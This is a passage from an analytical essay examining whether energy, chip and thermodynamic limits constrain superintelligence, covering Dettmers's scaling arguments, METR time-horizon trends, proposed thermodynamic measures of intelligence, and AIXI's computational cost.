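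Sandberg also argued that people and machines need not use the same energy for the same task. A person takes about an hour to sort a thousand items because each comparison uses general-purpose thinking, while a computer sorts them almost instantly with operations suited to the job. Even a machine that imitates neurons can save computation. The full Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, but a simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the behaviour that matters. Special-purpose chips can save another factor of 10 to 100.

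Sandberg concluded that the brain's energy use proves only that a system can be that efficient. Other systems might do the same mental work with far more or far less energy. This objection also applies to Stiefel and Coggan's equation, whose factor f compares a brain with a machine that imitates it in detail.

### The cost of moving data

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that chips are close to their limits. He developed widely used methods for running AI models with numbers stored in fewer bits.

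He had earlier estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He doubted that anyone could build a computer to match it, partly because chipmaking tools were already near their physical limits. Six 100-megawatt data centres of Rubin chips would now together reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, at least at their peak.

Dettmers's 2025 essay uses the brain only as an analogy. He writes that human brains can't get bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy to feed both her own brain and the baby's, and that digital computers are approaching a similar limit. But the limit he describes comes from human digestion and doesn't apply to a data centre, which can connect to another power plant.

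Dettmers's argument about chips starts from the fact that a computer has to bring data together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the data still have to cross the chip. Chips keep recently used data in several caches, and the larger ones are slower mainly because they are farther from the arithmetic circuits. He says a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use it.

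Measurements support him on this. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* lists energy figures from 2016. Fetching data from off-chip memory used roughly 1,200 to 2,400 times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and fetching it from the nearest cache used about nine times as much.

Programs can reduce the energy needed to move data by using each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n^3 operations on 2n^2 inputs, and each input is used in n multiplications. If n is several thousand and the chip can keep the numbers close at hand, fetching them adds little to the energy used by the arithmetic. Moving data therefore makes some programs use much more energy than others, but it doesn't set a maximum for intelligence.

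Dettmers goes further and says that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal because it is efficient at both local computation and gathering distant information. He gives no proof. Even if he is right, his claim would concern only the resources each step uses, and a different learning method might need fewer steps.

### The end of chip improvements

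Dettmers argues that AI chips stopped making real gains in performance for the price in about 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once. These include dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory next to the processor, and a move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. He says the remaining gains will come from better design of racks, the cabinets in which many chips work together, and he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

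The chips of 2026 partly support his argument. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is hardly more efficient than the H100 of four years earlier, and much of the recent gain has come from using numbers with fewer bits. But Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limit for present technology is still about 180 times the efficiency of 16-bit chips. If efficiency stalls well before that limit, the cause will be the difficulty and cost of manufacturing.

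### Exponential resources for linear progress

Dettmers's more general premise is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. He gives particle physics as an example, where each new experiment costs more and has lately taught physicists less. As a formula, the premise is

P = a log10 C + b,

where P is performance, C is the resources, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, a, to performance. Dettmers argues that improving GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, used to supply the exponential growth at little extra cost. Without it, developers must spend exponentially more, and he gave them "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further scaling became physically infeasible.

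The size of the slowdown depends on where the growth in C comes from. If C is effective compute, multiplying Genewein and colleagues' growth rates for hardware, investment and algorithms gives about 11-fold growth per year. If hardware stopped improving and the other two continued, C would still grow 7.5-fold per year. By Dettmers's own formula, progress would be only about 17 percent slower.

Growth in investment is harder to keep up, because multiplying spending by 2.5 each year makes it almost a hundred times as large after five years. If investment stopped growing too, better algorithms alone would sustain a little under half the present rate of progress. That estimate might be too optimistic, since researchers use large amounts of compute to find better algorithms. Still, by this calculation, an end to chip improvements would not by itself end progress.

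Dettmers applies the same premise to superintelligence. He expects a very capable AI would run into the same diminishing returns as people when it tried to improve itself, so its gains would be incremental. This is a reason to doubt runaway self-improvement, but the formula has no maximum for P, so it can't be used to work out how capable AI can become.

His claim that AGI will never happen also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He thinks robots will have limited effects because data about the physical world are expensive to collect. An AI could surpass people at every kind of mental work and still not count as AGI under his definition.

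### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), even the best training runs of the time often used only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and models answering users often used less than 10 percent. Fu argued that better software and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of this capacity. He also pointed out that people were judging models trained on older hardware, so the effects of the newest and largest clusters had yet to appear.

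Going from 20 percent to full use would multiply the available computing by five, which equals about eight months of growth at the rate in Genewein and colleagues' figures. No real program reaches 100 percent. So developers can make this gain only once, like those Dettmers lists.

It may also be hard to obtain, for the reason Dettmers gives. When a language model writes a reply for one user, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each word or word fragment, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle most of the time. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each parameter several times per fetch. Dettmers and Fu debated these points in *The End of GPU Scaling*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, where Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data between memory and processor.

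### Dettmers on coding agents

Dettmers expects a great deal from existing AI. In *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (January 2026), he described eight months of using coding agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. He thought agents should write more than 90 percent of all code and text. An AI model had written more than 95 percent of his essay against AGI from his dictated thoughts.

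He also reported failures, such as spending more than 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, then timing himself and finding that ordinary Gmail was faster. He expects people to keep directing agents even if agents can eventually do everything, because a limited number of chips can't do everything at once. This argument from physical limits is more modest than the one in his earlier essay. Scarce computing forces people to choose what AI works on, but it doesn't prevent AI from being able to do the work.

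Dettmers's research on agents also shows how much performance can improve without a larger model. He started with a small language model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which programs fix reported bugs in real software. The model often misspelled function names when looking them up. When he added a search that found the nearest real name, the score rose to 7 percent. Completing commands the model had left unfinished raised it to 14 percent, and further fixes brought it to 24 percent, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time.

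### Laws, trends and assumptions

The premises in these arguments differ in how firmly they limit future machines:

| Premise | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Computing takes space, and signals take time to cross it | Physical law | Holds for every computer |
| Fetching data uses far more energy than arithmetic | Engineering trend | Measured, but programs can reuse data |
| Chips gain little efficiency at a fixed precision | Engineering trend | Fits the H100 and Rubin |
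| A superintelligence must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of millions of brains | Assumption about intelligence | None |
| Each further gain in intelligence takes a constant multiple of resources | Assumption about intelligence | Similar patterns in language models' prediction errors |

The physical law in the first row is undisputed, but it allows machines far larger than today's. The trends could make such machines expensive, but concluding that they are impossible requires one of the two assumptions about intelligence, and neither comes from physics.

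### The forecasts in late 2026

The one or two more years of scaling that Dettmers forecast will end between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Public data on training runs don't help much, because the leading developers seldom publish such figures and the largest known run is still Grok 4's, from 2025. But larger runs are clearly feasible. A 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips running at 20 percent of its peak 8-bit speed would perform about 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, twice as much as Grok 4's training.

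Dettmers had also suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, and 2026 has gone against him there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt software tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

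probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the time people need for a task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than people do.

In mid-January 2026, about a month after Dettmers's essay, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that she then expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and that a new model reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated these measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, they found that the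 best models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The task sets differ, so the two measurements are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign of a plateau.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

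These results could still fit Dettmers's formula, because he doesn't specify a unit of progress. If each fixed gain in P doubles the time horizon, a steady rise in P makes the horizon grow exponentially. The horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A claim about diminishing returns requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in intelligence, and no one has developed such a scale.

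There is other evidence that progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment that found Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the gains with the resources behind them.

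Progress is weaker on work that a computer can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff found none of the designs useful, though newer models came closer to an acceptable standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons with data on real research tasks inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

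These gaps are a good reason not to equate a horizon of a work week with general intelligence. But Newsroom America reports an explanation for them that has little to do with energy or chips. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

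## Attempts at a thermodynamic theory of intelligence

The figures in the energy arguments against superintelligence come from brain simulations or trends in chips. Since 2025, several researchers have tried a more direct approach, defining intelligence as a quantity that thermodynamics can limit. If such a definition worked, it might supply the missing figure for the fewest operations or the least heat that a given level of intelligence requires.

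### Watts per unit of intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, starts from a fixed list of tasks. An AI system's intelligence score is

I = Σ w_i P_i,

where P_i is how well the system does on task i, from 0 to 1, and w_i is a weight for the task's difficulty. The list is a practical substitute for the Legg-Hutter measure, which covers all computable environments and can't be computed.

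The system runs for a time τ at temperature T and performs N irreversible operations, each of which erases a bit. By Landauer's principle, it must release at least N kT ln 2 of heat. Real hardware uses F times as much, so its power is P = F N kT ln 2/τ. Perrier then assumes that the score can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations:

I ≤ αN.

Dividing the power by the score gives

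P/I ≥ F kT ln 2/(ατ).

The right side is the minimum number of watts a system needs for each unit of intelligence. The result looks like a law for all programs because N has dropped out and α now stands for everything unknown about algorithms. α is the maximum score per erasure, and Perrier's paper gives neither a value for it nor a method of calculating one.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks with a weight of 1 each, and two programs solve all of them in one second. The first program makes 10^12 erasures and the second makes 10^9. If we knew only the first program, we could set α to 10^-10. On ideal hardware at 300 kelvin, where F is 1, the floor would then be 2.9 × 10^-11 watts per point. The second program needs only a thousandth of that power, so to keep the inequality true we have to raise α to 10^-7, which lowers the floor to match. A third program might lower it again. We can fix α only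 when we know the highest ratio of score to erasures that any program can achieve. But 1/α is then the fewest erasures per point, which is the compute requirement we wanted to derive from the theory.

There may be no finite α. Perrier argues that planning needs irreversible operations because an agent has to merge possible histories and overwrite its memory. But a machine that uses Bennett's reversible procedure has only its inputs and answers left to erase. If the 100 tasks have yes-or-no answers, the answers take up 100 bits however much planning went into them. The minimum heat would then depend on how long the questions and answers are, not on how hard the questions are. Perrier calls F = 1 the reversible limit, but setting F = 1 removes only the hardware's waste and leaves N unchanged.

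Measuring intelligence per watt makes slower machines look better, because watts are a rate, unlike the score. If two machines use the same energy to earn the same score, but one takes a day and the other a second, the slower one uses 1/86,400 as many watts per point. Measuring joules per point would avoid this.

The formula makes more sense as a way to compare hardware. N is the same whether a given image classifier runs on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip or a neuromorphic chip, which imitates the spikes of neurons. Only F differs. Perrier expects F to be highest on the ordinary processor and lowest on the neuromorphic chip, but reports no measurements.

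### Does the second theorem follow?

Perrier's second theorem is more ambitious, because α doesn't appear in it. It concerns a system that changes from state x to state y in a time τ, and it uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it is given y. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

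I/P ≤ (1/τ)[log(1/p) − K(x|y)] + log(1/δ),

where p is the probability of the change from x to y.

The proof has two premises about ΔK, the increase in complexity from x to y. The score is at most αΔK, and the power is at least ΔK kT ln 2/τ. Dividing one by the other gives

I/P ≤ ατ/(kT ln 2).

ΔK cancels, so p and K(x|y) no longer limit anything. This leaves the first theorem, inverted, for hardware with F = 1.

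The proof does show that ΔK is probably above certain values, but a minimum for ΔK can't cap the score, because the premise lets the score rise with ΔK. The proof relies on a result from *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023), which shows that a system's entropy is very unlikely to fall by much more than log(1/δ) bits but sets no limit on how much it can rise.

A numerical example shows that the theorem conflicts with its premises. Suppose a memory of 1,000 zeros turns into a random string in one second. Then p is 2^-1000, ΔK is about 1,000 bits and K(x|y) is close to zero. With δ at one in a thousand, the theorem caps I/P at about 1,000. But if α is 1, the premises allow a score of 1,000 at a power of 2.9 × 10^-18 watts, a ratio of 3.5 × 10^20. The units don't match either, because measuring power in kilowatts would multiply I/P by a thousand and leave the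 cap unchanged.

The premise about power also applies Landauer's principle backwards. Randomizing a blank memory is the opposite of erasure, so it doesn't have to release any heat, and a suitable machine could even use it to turn heat into work.

The second theorem therefore doesn't follow from its premises. Neither does the third, a similar claim about systems that change their own structure. Perrier does acknowledge that the link between irreversible computation and intelligence is an assumption, and that it's unclear how generally it holds.

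### What Part II adds

*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) drops α and writes the floor directly in terms of N, as F N kT ln 2/(τI). This form makes it obvious that someone has to count the operations before calculating the floor.

The main new idea is the "algorithmic catalyst", a reusable structure, such as a trained network, that reduces the number of irreversible operations needed for a class of tasks. Like a chemical catalyst, it has to return close to its original state after each use. A table of stored answers doesn't qualify because it doesn't help with new tasks.

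Perrier argues that the information a catalyst contains about the class limits how much the catalyst can speed up the work. Perrier assumes that a solver finds the right program by searching through candidates. Each additional bit in the program's length doubles the number of candidates, so b bits of information about the class can shorten the search by a factor of at most about 2^b. A millionfold speed-up would take about 20 bits.

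This limit holds only if we compare the catalyst with a search for the program, not with a search for the solution. For example, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, fits in a program of perhaps 10,000 bits. On equations with 20,000 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, it is faster than trying every combination by a factor far larger than the 2^10,000 that the limit would allow.

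Perrier also calculates that, if the training data don't supply the information, installing it in the machine takes at least about one erasure per bit. This gives a minimum energy for training. Dividing that minimum by the energy saved on each query gives the number of queries after which the catalyst could have saved as much energy as its training used.

The paper works this out for logic puzzles with 100 yes-or-no variables whose 1,024 solutions form a regular pattern. Testing every combination takes 2^100 trials. If F is a billion, this uses about 3.6 × 10^18 joules, or twelve days of the world's electricity generation. A solver with the pattern built in can list the solutions using about 3 × 10^-9 joules. Describing the pattern takes about 1,100 bits. If the training data contain only five solutions, about 600 of those bits are missing, and installing them takes at least 2 × 10^-9 joules.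 With eleven suitable solutions, the data determine the pattern and this minimum drops to zero, although the machine still has to work the pattern out.

We can count the operations in this example because we know both solvers. Perrier's limit applies to the ratio between the two counts, so even a correct limit on the speed-up doesn't determine the fewest operations that any solver needs. Establishing that minimum would take a separate proof, like the one for sorting.

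### Epiplexity

Another approach is to measure what a system learns instead of how well it scores. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, introduced a measure of the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. Take all the programs that can predict the data X within a time limit. A full description of the data using program P needs the program itself plus a record of whatever it fails to predict, and its expected length is

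|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data. The length of the program that makes this sum smallest is the epiplexity. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to the learner.

A simple repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a learner with realistic computing power can't find any pattern in it, even though a short program produced it.

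To test the idea, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The rules were about equally simple, but the models learned one quickly and made no progress on a second, whose output they could not distinguish from random. On a third they kept improving with more compute, and this rule produced the most epiplexity. For neural networks, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve of prediction error during training and the error's final level.

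In this definition, the amount of compute is an input. More compute usually uncovers more structure, but a system can also get better at a task while containing less structure. When the models had to predict the third rule many steps ahead, those with little compute learned a growing collection of moving patterns and collisions. Above a certain amount of compute, a model could apply the rule repeatedly instead. Its predictions improved, but the estimated epiplexity fell sharply because the program had become much shorter.

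Higher epiplexity can also improve performance on one task and not another. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made prediction harder and gave higher epiplexity. After further training, those models judged positions better than the others but solved chess puzzles about equally well. The researchers stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

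### Learned bits per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines an agent's learning efficiency as the number of new bits it acquires about its environment per joule. The paper uses Z for the unknown facts about the environment, such as the layout of a maze, and W for the agent's internal state, including its memory. It counts bits using the mutual information between W and Z, which is the amount by which knowing W reduces the uncertainty about Z.

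Their limit on this efficiency has three steps:

1. The agent learns about Z only through its data, so it can't gain more bits about Z than it gains about the data.
2. By an inequality that Goldt and Seifert published in 2017, the bits it gains about the data are at most (ΔS + Q/T)/(k ln 2), where Q is the heat released and ΔS is the increase in the memory's entropy.
3. If the agent keeps reusing the same memory in a closed cycle, ΔS is zero on average.

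An agent in a closed cycle can learn at most one bit for each kT ln 2 of heat it releases. At 300 kelvin, that is 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule, the same as the limit for erasure.

Takahashi and Hayashi also prove that this limit disappears if the agent is given memory that is already blank. Let Z be a string of n random bits, and give the agent n zeros. Wherever Z has a 1, the machine flips the matching bit of memory, so the memory ends up as an exact copy of Z. This procedure is reversible, because repeating it would make the memory blank again. A slow enough machine can therefore let the agent learn all n bits while producing as little heat as we like.

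The missing heat comes from making the zeros. If they started as random bits, erasing them released at least n kT ln 2 of heat, and including it restores the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore want anyone who reports bits per joule to include the energy used to prepare blank memory, and to report the learning speed, because learning with less heat takes longer.

Even with the full account, the minimum is tiny. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Learning that many bits must release at least about 5 × 10^-8 joules of heat, which is the energy a 20-watt brain uses in about two nanoseconds. The limit is so low because it depends only on how many bits the agent keeps, not on how much computing it does to find them. For instance, the minimum heat from learning a 256-bit encryption key is 7 × 10^-19 joules, whether someone reads the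 key on a piece of paper or tries 10^77 keys to find it.

### Why the measures depend on the benchmark

Takahashi and Hayashi offer their measures for comparing systems under the same conditions, and say that the numbers aren't universal. One reason is that someone has to choose Z. For a robot in a maze, Z could be just the positions of the walls, or also the colour of every floor tile. If it included the colours, a robot that memorized them would gain many bits without navigating any better. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend merging versions of an environment that the agent can't tell apart, but a robot with a camera can see the tiles, so merging wouldn't remove their colours from Z.

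The number of joules depends on similar choices, such as whether a laboratory counts only the energy the chips use or also includes cooling and idle power. For continuous quantities such as position, the number of bits also depends on how precisely the laboratory measures them.

Language models have no agreed Z, so Takahashi and Hayashi use a substitute, the number of bits a better model saves in encoding a text. They compare the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On a standard test, the smaller model needs 3.44 bits to encode each token (a word or word fragment) and the larger one needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more than training the smaller one, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

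The choice of a billion tokens was arbitrary. With ten billion, the same two models' gain would be 1 bit per joule instead of 0.1, because the saving grows with the length of the text and the training energy doesn't. The gap between 0.1 and the limit of 3.5 × 10^20 therefore doesn't show that training could become 10^21 times more efficient. The gain per joule is still useful for comparing two training methods on the same text.

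Their second measure is empowerment per joule. Empowerment is how much control an agent's actions give it over what it will later observe, so an agent that can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment. Takahashi and Hayashi treat it as a property of the agent's body and surroundings, not of its control program, so replacing a good program with a bad one would leave the number of bits unchanged. Empowerment therefore measures what a robot could do, and we can infer little from it about how intelligently the robot will act.

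If we knew how many bits a task required a system to learn, we could use the closed-cycle limit to calculate the minimum heat. Neither measure gives the number of bits, and the encryption key example shows that even a known number of bits can put little constraint on the number of operations.

### Work and useful structure

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, puts physical work in place of scores and learned bits. He defines intelligence as

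χ = W/I_irr,

where W is the work an agent brings about in its environment and I_irr is the information it processes irreversibly. W includes indirect effects, minus what would have happened if the agent had been passive.

By this definition, a detonator that sets off a tonne of TNT in response to one bit is extraordinarily intelligent. It releases about 4 × 10^9 joules for a single erased bit, while a chess program that wins every game does almost no physical work. Fagan's second version of the definition counts only work towards a chosen goal, but the detonator would still score well if the goal were demolition. He says the ratio doesn't directly measure success at tasks. The ratio also has no finite value for a fully reversible agent, because I_irr would be zero. The formula can't predict how much information a task requires an agent to process, because a researcher has to measure both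 the work and the information to use it.

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects that Perrier, Takahashi and Hayashi, and Fagan all fail to single out the internal structure that helps a system cope with its world. He would count only information about what matters for the system's survival or goals.

In his example, three simple agents each see two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorizes all four combinations, and the third memorizes only the irrelevant bit. The first two both acquire one useful bit and choose correctly every time in training. But over eight rounds the rule learner erases 16 bits and the memorizer 24, so the rule learner is 50 percent more efficient. The third agent also erases 16 bits but learns nothing useful. In a thousand new environments with varying amounts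 of irrelevant information, the rule learner succeeds in all of them, the memorizer in 54 percent, and the third agent in none.

Djordjevic assumed, based on how he designed the agents, that the simpler ones make two erasures per round and the memorizer makes three. His theory converts those numbers into an efficiency but can't rule out that a better design would need fewer erasures.

He separates efficiency from capability. A trained system that has stopped learning acquires no new structure, so its learning efficiency is zero even if it is highly capable. He defines capability as the average success rate across a chosen range of environments. This definition doesn't include energy, heat or operations, so researchers would have to find out by experiment how capability depends on compute.

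## Universal AI: a theory of the most intelligent agent possible

The thermodynamic theories all need somebody to choose the tasks. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, presents an older theory that tries to avoid this choice by including every task that a computer program could set. The theory's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, which Perrier replaced with a fixed list of tasks. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter also designed a time-limited version that needs a definite number of operations, which we can compare with Lloyd's physical limit.

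### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI builds on a prediction method that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose an unknown program is producing a sequence of bits, and we want to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

To get the weights, imagine feeding coin flips to a universal computer, which is a computer that can run any program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The probability that the output starts with the string x is therefore

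ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. This is Solomonoff's prior. To predict the next bit, we compare ξ for x followed by 0 with ξ for x followed by 1.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the preference for short programs with a question from intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. If the program for this formula is 30 bits longer than the program that counts in twos, it gets about a billionth as much weight.

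The method learns from very little data. Suppose the program behind the sequence is 1,000 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−1000). Each wrong prediction eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−1000), because the true program is never eliminated. The method can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. This bound doesn't limit how much computing each prediction takes.

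### From prediction to action

Hutter extended the method to an agent that acts. In each turn the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. An environment is a program q that turns actions into observations and rewards. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it, AIXI considers every policy p, meaning every rule for choosing actions, and picks the one with the highest value of

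Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q).

The sum covers every environment program q that fits everything the agent has seen. V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in environment q from now until the end of the planning period. AIXI takes the policy's next action, drops the programs that don't fit the result, and repeats the calculation.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. If an action would reveal which environment the agent is in, and knowing this would lead to more reward later, V already includes that reward.

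### The Legg-Hutter measure

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the same weighting into a score for any agent. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

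Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 12 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4096. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores 0.00024. A generalist that collects 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.091, about 370 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

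The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is. Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment is easy if it always gives the full reward. The weights also don't depend on computing time, so an environment with a short program gets a large weight even if that program takes a billion years to produce each observation.

Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people, because much of the human brain deals with information from human senses. Without knowing the human score, we couldn't work out how much compute an AGI needs, even if we knew how the score grew with compute.

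### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score because Hutter defined it to maximize the same weighted average. It is the best agent on average over all computable environments, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent with built-in knowledge of the Earth would do better on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI.

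Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property is very weak, because Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent has it, including one that does nothing. For any agent and any rival that acts differently at some point, there is a computable environment that rewards the agent forever for its first differing action and gives the rival no reward.

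AIXI may also never find a better option, because it stops exploring when it no longer expects exploration to increase its reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, designed an agent without this weakness, called AIQI. It predicts the total reward that would follow each possible action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. They proved that, with the right settings, AIQI eventually gets as close as desired to the best possible performance. This guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited experience, and only if AIQI's set of candidate predictors includes the correct one. AIXI has no such guarantee because it never acts at random.

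### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI would have to run every program to find the environments that fit its observations. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, so a computer that waited for every program to finish would never take its first action. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of the programs that run forever this way.

A computer can approximate some quantities that it can't compute exactly. For example, as it runs more programs for longer, its estimate of Solomonoff's prior rises towards the true value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that a computer can't even approximate AIXI in its standard form, partly because it can't always tell whether two actions have exactly equal value or one is slightly better. They found a version that a computer can approximate and that is optimal to within any chosen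 margin. The program can give a provisional answer at any time, and after enough time this answer is right to within the margin, but nobody can tell when enough time has passed.

Hutter deliberately separated the amount of data an agent needs from the amount of computing it needs, and illustrated the difference with encryption. The RSA cipher relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. A program that decrypts messages by searching for the factors is very short, so AIXI could easily learn to break the cipher from very few examples. A real computer may be unable to break it because the program takes so long to run.

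### The time-limited version

Hutter's practical substitute is AIXItl, where t is a limit on computing steps and l a limit on program length. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it lists every string of bits up to a certain length and checks which ones are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward. It keeps the programs that pass and have at most l bits.
2. In each turn, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program puts out an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow.
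3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise a bad program could win every turn by putting out an enormous estimate.

There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each turn takes about t × 2^l steps. AIXItl matches or beats every program within the two limits that has a short enough proof, measured by the rewards the programs can justify. If a superintelligent program meets these conditions, AIXItl will do as well without anyone having to find that program. The theorem doesn't cover programs that act well but can't justify their actions with a good estimate.

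A budget of t × 2^l is sufficient, in the sense used for sorting, but absurdly large. If the superintelligent program took up a gigabyte, 2^l would have about 2.4 billion digits.

### How far a physical computer could get

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer performs at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds. If the machine had been running all that time, it could have performed about 2 × 10^68 operations, or 2^227.

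Even if AIXItl gave each program only one step, a search that large could cover programs of up to 227 bits, or about 28 bytes. That is about as long as five English words. The other operation counts from Lloyd's work give similar results:

| Computer | Operations since the Big Bang | Longest programs it could search |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 4 × 10^57 | 24 bytes |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 2 × 10^68 | 28 bytes |
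| The whole universe | 10^120 | 50 bytes |

Converting ordinary matter into pure energy makes the computer tens of billions of times faster, but adds only four bytes because each extra bit doubles the work. For the same reason, it doesn't matter here whether Lloyd's disputed speed limit is exactly right.

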